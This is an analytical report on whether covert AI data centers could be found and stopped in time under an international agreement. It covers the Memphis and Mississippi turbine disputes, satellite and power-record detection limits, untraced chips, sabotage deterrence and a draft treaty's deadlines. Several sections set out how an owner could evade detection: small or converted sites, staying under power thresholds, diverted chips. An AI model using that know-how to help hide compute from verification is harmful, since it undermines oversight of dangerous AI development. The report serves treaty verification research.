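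8. commissioning

The Electrolux factory had already been through the first six stages. It also came with a cooling tower, heavy power feeds and air conditioning, according to Michigan Public, so xAI had a head start on the seventh. CoStar writes that the building looks like little more than a typical warehouse from outside.

The roof also hid the layout. The Federation suggests that analysts could estimate how many rows of computers a hall will hold from images of its open foundations, but they can't see the foundations of a finished factory. Syria's reactor and North Korea's older enrichment hall posed the same problem.

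Power equipment was harder to hide. xAI ran gas turbines outdoors while it waited for a larger grid connection, and they were visible to neighbors and satellites. If the factory had already had a large enough grid connection, outsiders would have seen much less.

### The Memphis turbines

The turbines began to appear in June 2024, and residents noticed them first. In July someone with no connection to xAI posted satellite images of them on X, and a news story used the images to identify the likely maker of the smaller units. The Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county health department for its records on the address. On August 1 the county replied that it had no permit applications or meeting notes about xAI.

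On August 26 the center and four community and environmental groups sent the department a letter, Pearson, Adams and colleagues' *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024). It counted at least 18 turbines in commercial satellite images and put their combined capacity at about 100 megawatts. Outsiders had taken less than three months to notice the turbines and work out roughly what they were.

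Agreeing on what the law required took much longer. The county told NPR that it regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for mobile ones. The EPA said it was looking into the matter. The August letter argued that federal rules treat a turbine above a certain size as a stationary source of pollution even if it sits on a trailer. Four of the turbines were about 15 times that size.

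xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. On March 31 a photographer in a small plane took pictures that showed 35. The mayor said that only 15 of them were running, so the center arranged another flight with a thermal camera, and the images it released on April 24 showed more than 30 in operation.

The Federation of American Scientists' study wrongly says that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which would mean that 20 of the 35 were over the limit. The county's reply of August 2024 and the January application both contradict this. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that none of the turbines had a permit until July 2025. The study also credits the plane with discovering the unpermitted turbines, but the August letter had already reported 18 of them, counted from satellite images.

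On June 17 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organization NAACP, gave xAI the 60 days' notice that the Clean Air Act requires before a lawsuit. The county approved the 15 turbines on July 2. Other turbines were still in use that day, according to the center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI later removed them. A satellite image from October 19 shows 12 turbines.

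| Step | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First turbines to first documented count | June to August 26, 2024 | Up to 12 weeks |
| First count to photograph of 35 turbines | August 26, 2024 to March 31, 2025 | 7 months |
| Photograph to evidence that most were running | March 31 to April 24, 2025 | 24 days |
| Evidence to notice of a lawsuit | April 24 to June 17, 2025 | 54 days |
| Notice of a lawsuit to permit for 15 | June 17 to July 2, 2025 | 15 days |
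| Permit to image showing 12 | July 2 to October 19, 2025 | 109 days |

The response took 93 days from the aerial photograph, or about 13 months from the arrival of the first turbines. An 87-day training run that started on September 2, 2024 would have finished in late November, seven months before the permit. These times are a poor measure of how fast a government could act in an emergency, because the dispute was about air pollution and nobody involved was trying to stop the computers. By May 2025 the site was also drawing 150 megawatts from the grid, so removing turbines would no longer have shut it down.

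The count of 12 turbines in October is consistent with the permit, and the Federation takes it as proof that xAI had changed its behavior. But the count can't show whether the pollution controls the permit required were working.

### Later rulings and a second round in Mississippi

The center appealed the permit, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal in December 2025 by six votes to one, the Tri-State Defender reported. A month later the EPA stated that even portable and temporary turbines need permits, which supported the August 2024 letter's argument.

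By then the dispute had spread to the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2. The state regulator had told xAI in July 2025 that temporary turbines on trailers would be exempt from permitting. The NAACP alleges in its lawsuit that xAI installed the turbines without permits between August and December, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Neighbors began complaining about the noise in November. In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 turbines, and in April the NAACP sued over the turbines that xAI had been running without a permit.

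The opponents gave notice of a lawsuit about six months after the first turbines arrived in Southaven, compared with about 12 months in Memphis. They moved faster the second time because they had already done the legal work once and knew what to look for. In the same way, analysts recognized North Korea's newer enrichment building because they had seen a similar one.

The courts were slower. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the Southaven plant is not exempt as a "mobile source". By then, Colossus 2's first cluster had been running for just over a year. The lawsuit is still undecided. In July, the company, which was already part of SpaceX, had said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

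### Following a known site from above

The Federation's study covers "hyperscale" data centers, those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It uses ordinary optical satellite images. Those from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are free, and their ten-meter pixels are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Identifying generators, cooling units and substations requires pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and a recent image at that resolution costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A government could easily afford one every week for a single suspicious site, but not for every warehouse-sized building in a country.

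One of the study's two cases is a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image taken on May 3, 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards there. Khazna said in mid-October that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a marked-out perimeter and the beginnings of a road.

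Later announcements were less reliable. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion on August 22. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, according to the study. Khazna had first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

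Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, while a government breaking an agreement would want to understate it. Analysts could detect either from the same images if they were already watching the site. The study's eight images of Ajman span about 18 months, with a longest gap of 164 days. xAI took 131 days to go from first site work to 100,000 running chips at Colossus 1. Analysts relying on a similar set of images could have missed the entire construction of a project like that, though they could have bought more images to fill the gap.

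The study concludes that optical images are better for tracking the construction of known data centers than for finding unknown ones. Even large halls can look too generic to pick out, and smaller data centers may sit inside existing buildings without any of the usual features. Archive images are easier to obtain than new ones, and a finished data center changes little from month to month.

### The objection from Heim and Pilz

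Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the computing power behind AI, had been more skeptical in late 2024. According to the Federation's summary, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation agrees that images can't show chips under a roof, but replies that analysts can use images to verify construction progress and roughly estimate capacity.

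Later work has weakened the objection about power. Epoch AI estimates a site's cooling capacity from the number and size of its fans. In the two cases where it could obtain the true figure, its estimates were almost exactly right. But the method depends on recognizing the equipment. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one such site can hold tens of thousands of chips.

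Heim and Pilz are still right about the chips. When Epoch has no direct information about which chips a data center uses, it infers the type from records of the owner's purchases, then calculates the number from the estimated power use. Those records exist because companies buy chips openly, and smuggled chips would not appear in them. Analysts might be able to tell that a covert site used 100 megawatts, but they would have to guess how much computing power it had.

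Outsiders who know who owns a data center may still not know who uses it. AI companies rent computers from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch notes that the arrangement for a given site is often secret.

### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

In November 2025 Epoch's database covered about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Thirteen months later it covered an estimated 46 percent. The database had grown from over a dozen sites to 99, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Texas has 15 of the sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance the mostly American collection.

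The half missing from Epoch's database may not be hidden, because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, and many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. Still, the database is a weak test of detection because most leads come from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. For example, after a newspaper mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

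They have also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park. A systematic search could presumably find more, at least where data centers cluster together.

Most public knowledge of China's AI data centers comes from Chinese announcements. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers, two of them outside China. Of the 207, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024, at least 40 more than this dedicated search of public sources found, though the two counts may define a data center differently.

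Strider and SCSP included only sites publicly announced before March 2025, so their list could not contain a covert data center. They also found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved had documented ties to the Chinese military, its defense industry or entities under American sanctions. These ties help with interpretation, but they don't show what a particular data center computes.

### More frequent pictures

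Observers can now look far more often than they could in the early nuclear cases. When Israel began building at Dimona, around 1958, there were no reconnaissance satellites. In the 1980s and 1990s, a civilian Landsat satellite passed over the same spot every 16 days and took pictures in which each pixel covered 30 meters of ground. Sharper images were rare outside governments. The six dated public images of Fordow from 2000 to 2007 were on average almost 18 months apart, and tunneling began unseen during the longest gap, which lasted more than four years.

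Low-resolution satellite images are now available about every three days, with pixels a third as wide as Landsat's. That allows about 43 images during the 131 days it took to build Colossus 1. One Landsat satellite would have taken about 68 images of a nuclear plant built over three years in the 1990s. At this resolution, more frequent images therefore make up for much of the shorter construction time, although clouds spoil some of them and repeated images of an unchanged factory roof reveal little.

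Governments once made nearly all discoveries of this kind, but then private analysts began to find sites such as Chinese missile fields in commercial images, according to Good Authority. Analysts can also compare radar images from repeated passes to detect small changes on the ground, a technique that Carnegie Corporation of New York describes for nuclear sites.

Thermal imaging may improve next. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters across, and it says a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK. Outsiders used a chartered plane to show that the turbines in Memphis were running. A satellite could make the same check over a country that would not allow such a flight.

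## Tests and estimates of finding hidden data centers

There seems to be no public case of an outsider finding a large covert data center built by a government. Researchers have instead tested a detection method on known sites, counted the chips that nobody has traced, and guessed how many a determined government could hide.

Most of this work estimates the chance that observers would find a site at all, or the number of chips they would miss, but the detection window depends on how long the search takes. A 90 percent chance of finding a site within two years would be little help against an owner who needs seven months to build it and train a model.

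### A classifier tested on known sites

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer released a classifier, a program that predicts from satellite images whether a building is a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognized every data center in its sample with a power capacity above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the four was a small university cluster.

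Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above 10 MW and might fail below that. But their sample contained no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range.

They don't report how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, and a perfect score means little if there were only a few. If a method finds a share p of such sites on average, its chance of finding all n sites in a random sample is pⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

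| Sites in the sample, all found | Lowest plausible success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

The four misses are also weak evidence, because a method that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

Hidden sites may also look different from the sample. The test used sites that people had already identified, because scoring a classifier requires knowing which buildings are data centers. Most of the owners had no reason to disguise these sites. A larger sample of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show how the classifier performs on disguised sites.

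Koopmanschap and Barten don't report a false-positive rate either, meaning how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center. That rate largely determines how long a search takes. Suppose a country has a million buildings big enough to hold 10 MW of computers, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Analysts would then have 10,000 false alarms to clear, which at 20 a day would take 500 working days, or about two years. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it would take ten weeks. Clymer's test therefore gives a chance of recognizing a site from its picture, but nobody can convert that into a search time without the false-positive rate.

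### Why small sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten examine at what size detection stops working. They argue that an agreement has to keep monitored chips from forbidden uses, track newly made chips, and find existing chips that are hidden. As AI training needs fewer chips, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks.

Their argument is mainly about cooling equipment, which is what distinguishes a data center from other buildings when seen from above:

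| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would not stand out in this way. A 12-meter container can hold 100 H100-equivalents.

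Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But a steady 10 MW load could also come from a factory, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine, and the United States alone has 137 known mining sites. At 0.1 MW, a data center is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

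Satellite images and electricity records can each reveal sites that the other misses, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent. If each missed 30 percent of sites independently, only 9 percent would escape both. The real gain from using both is probably smaller, because both methods get worse as a site shrinks and so tend to miss the same sites.

The number of candidate sites also affects search time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower threshold, at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, and can only narrow the number of sites to between about 1,325 and 30,000. Inspectors who could visit 100 sites a month would need five months for the first group and between 13 months and 25 years for the second. These counts include only buildings already listed as data centers.

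All these limits assume that the owner isn't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if the owner is, observers can't fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. An owner may be able to disguise or suppress the signs that observers look for, and outsiders don't know how well intelligence agencies can combine their methods. This conclusion rests on what outsiders don't know, so it doesn't show that such a site would stay secret. They also say that active concealment needs more study and that their 10,000 figure rests on one analysis, Clymer's.

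A hidden data center that stays below a detection limit fixed in megawatts can also have more computing power each year, because chips are becoming more efficient. According to Scher and Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and the computing power that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. On that trend, chips five years newer than the H100 could do the same work on about 12 MW, barely above the size at which the classifier succeeded. Epoch AI's records for the two Colossus sites roughly fit the trend. The first had 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100s in September 2024. About a year later, the second needed around 240 MW for the equivalent of 278,000 H100s, which is 1.6 times as much computing power per watt.

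### Counting the chips that nobody has traced

Observers can also estimate how large a hidden data center could be by tracking who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China in general, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

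The reduction from 4.5 million untraced chips to one million is a judgement, since the paper doesn't calculate how many more chips investigators could trace. The limit also holds only if the known owners can account for all their chips. At the time, Epoch's map of data centers covered about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or about 15 percent. Roughly 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but no mapped location. Most are probably in ordinary commercial data centers, but a government could take over some of these chips without increasing the untraced total.

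Smuggling shows how many chips can disappear from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting directly support almost 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

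These chips evaded American officials, but many may be running in ordinary commercial data centers that the Chinese government knows about and could declare under an agreement, rather than in covert ones. Still, the 660,000 chips are about 3 percent of the 20.2 million, so a loss of that size is possible when enforcement is weak.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It published its findings in September 2026, at least eight months after the last shipment and possibly more than three and a half years after the first. Officials may have known earlier. The shipments were worth only $13.4 million in total, or fewer than 500 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, so they were far harder to spot than a consignment for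 a large cluster.

### Guesses about how many chips would escape

Nobody has tested how many chips would escape monitoring under an international agreement, so the published figures are judgements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has proposed an agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A member of its governance team expects monitors to locate the vast majority of existing chips. The researcher writes that nobody knows how many they would miss, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents.

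The researcher expects the number to fall over time, because hidden chips wear out and inspectors keep looking, while monitoring at the factories prevents replacements. But MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long chips last, so the speed of that decline is another unknown. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 catalog of 28 ways to check compliance, also relies on judgement, and ranks its mechanisms for covert projects by informally weighing their costs and benefits.

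In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centers that both can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the group expects to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide easily, and investigators would trace the others through chip makers' sales records. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, say about 99 percent of chips are in large data centers that a country could declare.

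The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert chips amounting to 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures assume that China starts a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently, China in hiding chips and the United States in carrying out the plan. A reader quotes the estimate below the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* suggestions for further research.

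Unambiguous evidence is a demanding standard. American analysts suspected Fordow for about three years before they reached high confidence, so by this standard it would have counted as undetected throughout that period. The 1.5 million also leaves out any detection after the agreement begins.

The scenario follows a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. On that world total, the published figures compare as follows:

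| Figure | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the supplement's range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Supplement's median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the supplement's range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Untracked chips, according to Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% | 3 million |

The figure of 98.5 percent tracked is therefore close to the supplement's pessimistic case, and the supplement's median would leave more than 99 percent tracked. MIRI made its guess when the world had far fewer chips, so it looks much lower than these numbers. As a share of 20.2 million, it is between 0.05 and 2.5 percent, which covers the supplement's whole range. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though both groups work in a small field and probably share many assumptions.

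Public researchers had linked only 78 percent of chips to an owner, so tracking 98.5 percent to a location would require much better information. Governments could get some of it by demanding sales records and sending inspectors. That would also require China to cooperate in checking its own companies, even though the supplement assumes it is cheating.

For later detection, the plan relies partly on technologies that still need work, such as lie detectors and ways of auditing AI systems without exposing their owners' secrets. The scenario projects that by 2040 these will make it possible to be very confident that no covert project exists. It gives lower odds of finding one without such tools, but still rates detection as very likely for a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents.

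The AI Futures Project writes that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains, and it thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis. The figures are best read as a careful guess about how many chips could go missing before a deal, and don't include a yearly chance of finding them afterwards.

### How much time the missing chips would give observers

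An estimate of the number of hidden chips implies a production time. The table uses the training run from the earlier examples, which takes 87 days on 100,000 H100s, and assumes that the owner can run all the hidden chips as one cluster. The last column gives the chance that observers notice the cluster during the run, assuming they take two years on average to discover such a site.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Length of run | Chance of notice during the run |
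| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2.4 years | 70% |
| 100,000 | 87 days | 11% |
| 500,000 | 17 days | 2% |
| 1.5 million | 6 days | Under 1% |

Across MIRI's range, a run would therefore last anywhere from more than two years to less than three weeks. Using the same discovery rate for all the clusters is too pessimistic, because the larger ones would be easier to notice. But to have even a 50 percent chance of noticing the 500,000-chip cluster during its run, observers would need to discover such sites within 25 days on average. They have the best chance of catching a large cluster while its owner is still collecting chips and building.

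The AI Futures Project is far more optimistic because it considers a different dangerous output, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach one, because it takes many rounds of research and experiments rather than a single training run. At the same discovery rate of once every two years, observers would have a 99 percent chance of noticing a project within ten years.

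The estimate of a decade depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so the covert project has 1/200 as much computing power as open research. If the same rule holds for a cut that large, the covert project would be about 62 times slower. If open research needed three months, a figure used only for illustration, the covert project would need about 15 years, or between 4.5 and 30 years across the group's range.

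Fewer chips may be enough if algorithms improve. Alexander warns that training AI systems that now require city-sized data centers could later take only a university department's hardware, which anyone could hide. MIRI cites early research finding that about two-thirds of recent innovations in AI methods took less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. Hidden researchers could therefore improve algorithms at sites far below any detection limit, although they might need a larger cluster to prove that their ideas work at scale.

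The detection window could be weeks for an agreement that forbids a particular training run. It could be years if the agreement only has to stop a covert project from overtaking the rest of the world, and saving 20 months on construction would then matter much less.

### If sites are built faster

Observers get some of their best evidence while a site is changing. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that optical and radar images of underwater data centers were most useful during construction and maintenance. The paper describes these sites as an unlikely choice for evading an agreement, but the finding also applies to data centers on land. A four-month retrofit therefore gives observers little time to see changes.

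The cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on stays visible after construction ends, but workers install it late. Suppose an owner installs it two months before a three-month training run begins. Analysts then have five months to spot it before the run ends. If checking the site and responding takes two months, they have to spot it within the first three. A yearly search of the whole country would have a 25 percent chance of falling in that period, while a search every three months would always catch the equipment, provided the analysts recognize it. If checking and responding takes five months or more, even daily searches would be too late.

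Collecting the chips could take longer than building the site. The AI Futures Project assumes that a diversion effort starts a year before the agreement. If the owner builds during that year and then trains for three months, the project lasts 15 months from the first diverted chip. In the earlier examples, observers need eight months, including one to notice the diversion, so they would finish seven months before the training ends. If noticing instead takes eight months, as long as the gap between the latest shipments and C4ADS's publication, observers would need all 15 months. Construction speed doesn't affect that result as long as the building is ready before the chips are.

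### If sites are smaller

Spreading chips over many small sites makes each site harder to find but gives observers more chances to find one. If 500,000 H100-equivalents are spread over 50 sites, and observers have a 5 percent chance of finding each site during the project, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. With 500 sites and a 0.5 percent chance for each, the chance of finding at least one is almost the same. Splitting up the chips helps the owner keep every site hidden only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than its size.

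Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests it could, at least between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, because the smaller sites lack the unusual cooling equipment. The calculation also treats the sites as independent. One informant or one set of purchase records could expose all of them, but a careful owner might keep them separate enough to prevent that. Finding one of 50 sites would take away only 2 percent of the owner's computing power, but it could prove a violation and start a wider search.

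Smaller sites also employ fewer people and produce fewer documents, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so whistleblowers and public records are less useful for finding each one. Linking the sites for one training run would probably slow the run down, so observers would regain some of the time they lose for detection.

### If sites are inside existing buildings

Clymer's result is least informative about converted buildings, which are also the fastest to fit out. A cooling tower is suspicious beside a small building, but 43 percent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one. In a region with 10,000 buildings, a search for cooling towers would flag at most about 300 if all the buildings were small and 4,300 if all were large. At 20 checks a day, analysts would need three weeks to check the 300 and about ten months to check the 4,300. Colossus 1 could have gone from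 first site work to a finished training run in seven months.

Electricity records could shorten the list considerably, since few of those large buildings would draw 10 MW around the clock. But observers would need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and a foreign government running a covert project would be very unlikely to allow that.

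## Whether a response could come in time

Once observers have found and identified a hidden data center, governments still have to act before its owner finishes. Nearly all the evidence on how quickly they could act is policy analysis and argument. The closest things to a test are two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, which David Abecassis describes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). In these games, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down. But Abecassis, who calls the sample limited, had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes stopped AI development. *Refining MAIM* gives no response times.

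### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything), because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Each power would therefore sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and expecting sabotage would discourage both from starting one.

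A government would first use espionage to learn what a rival is building and how far it has got. It could then move up a ladder of responses:

1. covert sabotage, such as hackers or insiders quietly spoiling a training run
2. open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply
3. physical attacks on data centers or their power plants
4. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI

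Hendrycks and colleagues think data centers are easy targets. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and most AI companies have such weak security that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on them. An owner could bury the computers, but construction would then take up to three to five times as long, or six to ten years for a campus that would otherwise take two, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. An owner can therefore build quickly or build something hard to destroy, but probably not both. A converted factory might be running in four months, but only an ordinary factory roof would protect it.

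A missile takes minutes to arrive, so most of the response time would go into deciding whether to fire it. That decision depends on what counts as a reason to attack.

### Red lines that leave time to act

A red line is an act that a government has said will trigger a response. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks suggests making "intelligence recursion" a red line. In intelligence recursion, thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. Hendrycks expects the process to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it.

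Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. An owner can start a recursion in a data center that already exists, so a government that waits for one gets no benefit from the build time, whether four months or two years. Developers can also approach recursion gradually. Their models already help with AI research and will help a little more each year, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act.

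*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. AI development has no moment like a missile launch, which is unmistakable and visible in time to react. Even if a rival project is in the open, foreign governments may be unable to judge how dangerous its AI is. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous, and this would have to change before anyone could convincingly threaten to bomb one.

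Jason Ross Arnold is more worried about speed. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that rapid progress could leave too little time for anyone to identify a breakthrough and act on it. The breakthrough might come from better algorithms, which counting chips and data centers would not reveal. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, partly because the model had needed much less infrastructure than they expected. A government with poor information would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking what might be a harmless cloud computing project. If each side expects the other to attack early, both have a reason to attack first.

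Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. That range is too wide to settle the question. Observers who need eight months would have time to stop a two-year recursion but not a four-month one. Spies already inside the project might notice it at once, but their government would still need time to decide what to do.

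Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Vague red lines may well deter an attack, but they leave less time to respond to one, because a government that hasn't decided what it will respond to has to decide during the crisis.

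Their best answer is that inspections and other transparency measures would let governments set earlier red lines. Abecassis also wants earlier red lines, set at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Observers could then start responding during construction, so the build time would again add to the time they have. But such red lines would also restrict useful AI, since ordinary cloud companies concentrate chips too.

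Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept those inspections, but Abecassis calls this circular, because without inspections a government can't tell when to carry out the threat.

### What an attack would gain

Wildeford and Delaney point out that an owner could rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. Faster construction makes both easier. Israel's strike on Al Kibar destroyed about six years of work, but a strike on a four-month retrofit might delay the owner by only four months if the owner had a second building and enough spare chips. If the chips were destroyed too, replacing them could take much longer. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

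Sabotage that only slows a project can still be useful. Suppose a developer needs four months for a retrofit and three more for a training run. If hackers halved the speed of the training run from its first day, the project would take ten months instead of seven, and observers who need eight months would have two to spare. This makes the tabletop exercises seem less discouraging than Abecassis suggests, since delay may be all that a slower response needs. But the hackers would have to get in early, and developers who monitor training closely could notice the damage and go back to an earlier copy of the model.

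Fear of retaliation could also delay a response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage of an American data center would have to weigh that risk, and might decide that even American dominance was better than nuclear war.

### A treaty with deadlines

An agreement could settle some of these questions in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, a three-hundredth the size of those in the earlier examples. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. A hidden cluster that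 large would therefore break the agreement as soon as someone assembled it, before any training began.

The draft sets these time limits:

| Step | Time allowed |
| --- | --- |
| First register of all clusters above the limit | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Updates to the register | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Acknowledging another member's concern | 36 hours |
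| Explaining the suspicious activity | 5 days |
| Deciding on a challenge inspection | No limit |
| Letting inspectors into the site | 24 hours after the decision |
| Sanctions or other enforcement | No limit |

The five-day limit is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply. If both governments acted immediately, inspectors could enter a suspicious building within about a week of the first complaint.

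A response might not come at once, though, because a challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Taken literally, this requirement lets either country block an inspection of its own sites. Letting inspections go ahead unless both members object would remove this weakness, but each country would then lose its veto over foreign inspectors on its territory.

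If inspections don't resolve the problem, members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. A member with credible evidence doesn't need the council's permission for these, though the council reviews each one afterwards. In an emergency the member could also skip the earlier steps, so a country that blocked an inspection could still face an attack.

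Scher and colleagues also propose a schedule for finding existing clusters once the agreement takes effect:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding it | Time it needs to reach the banned training size |
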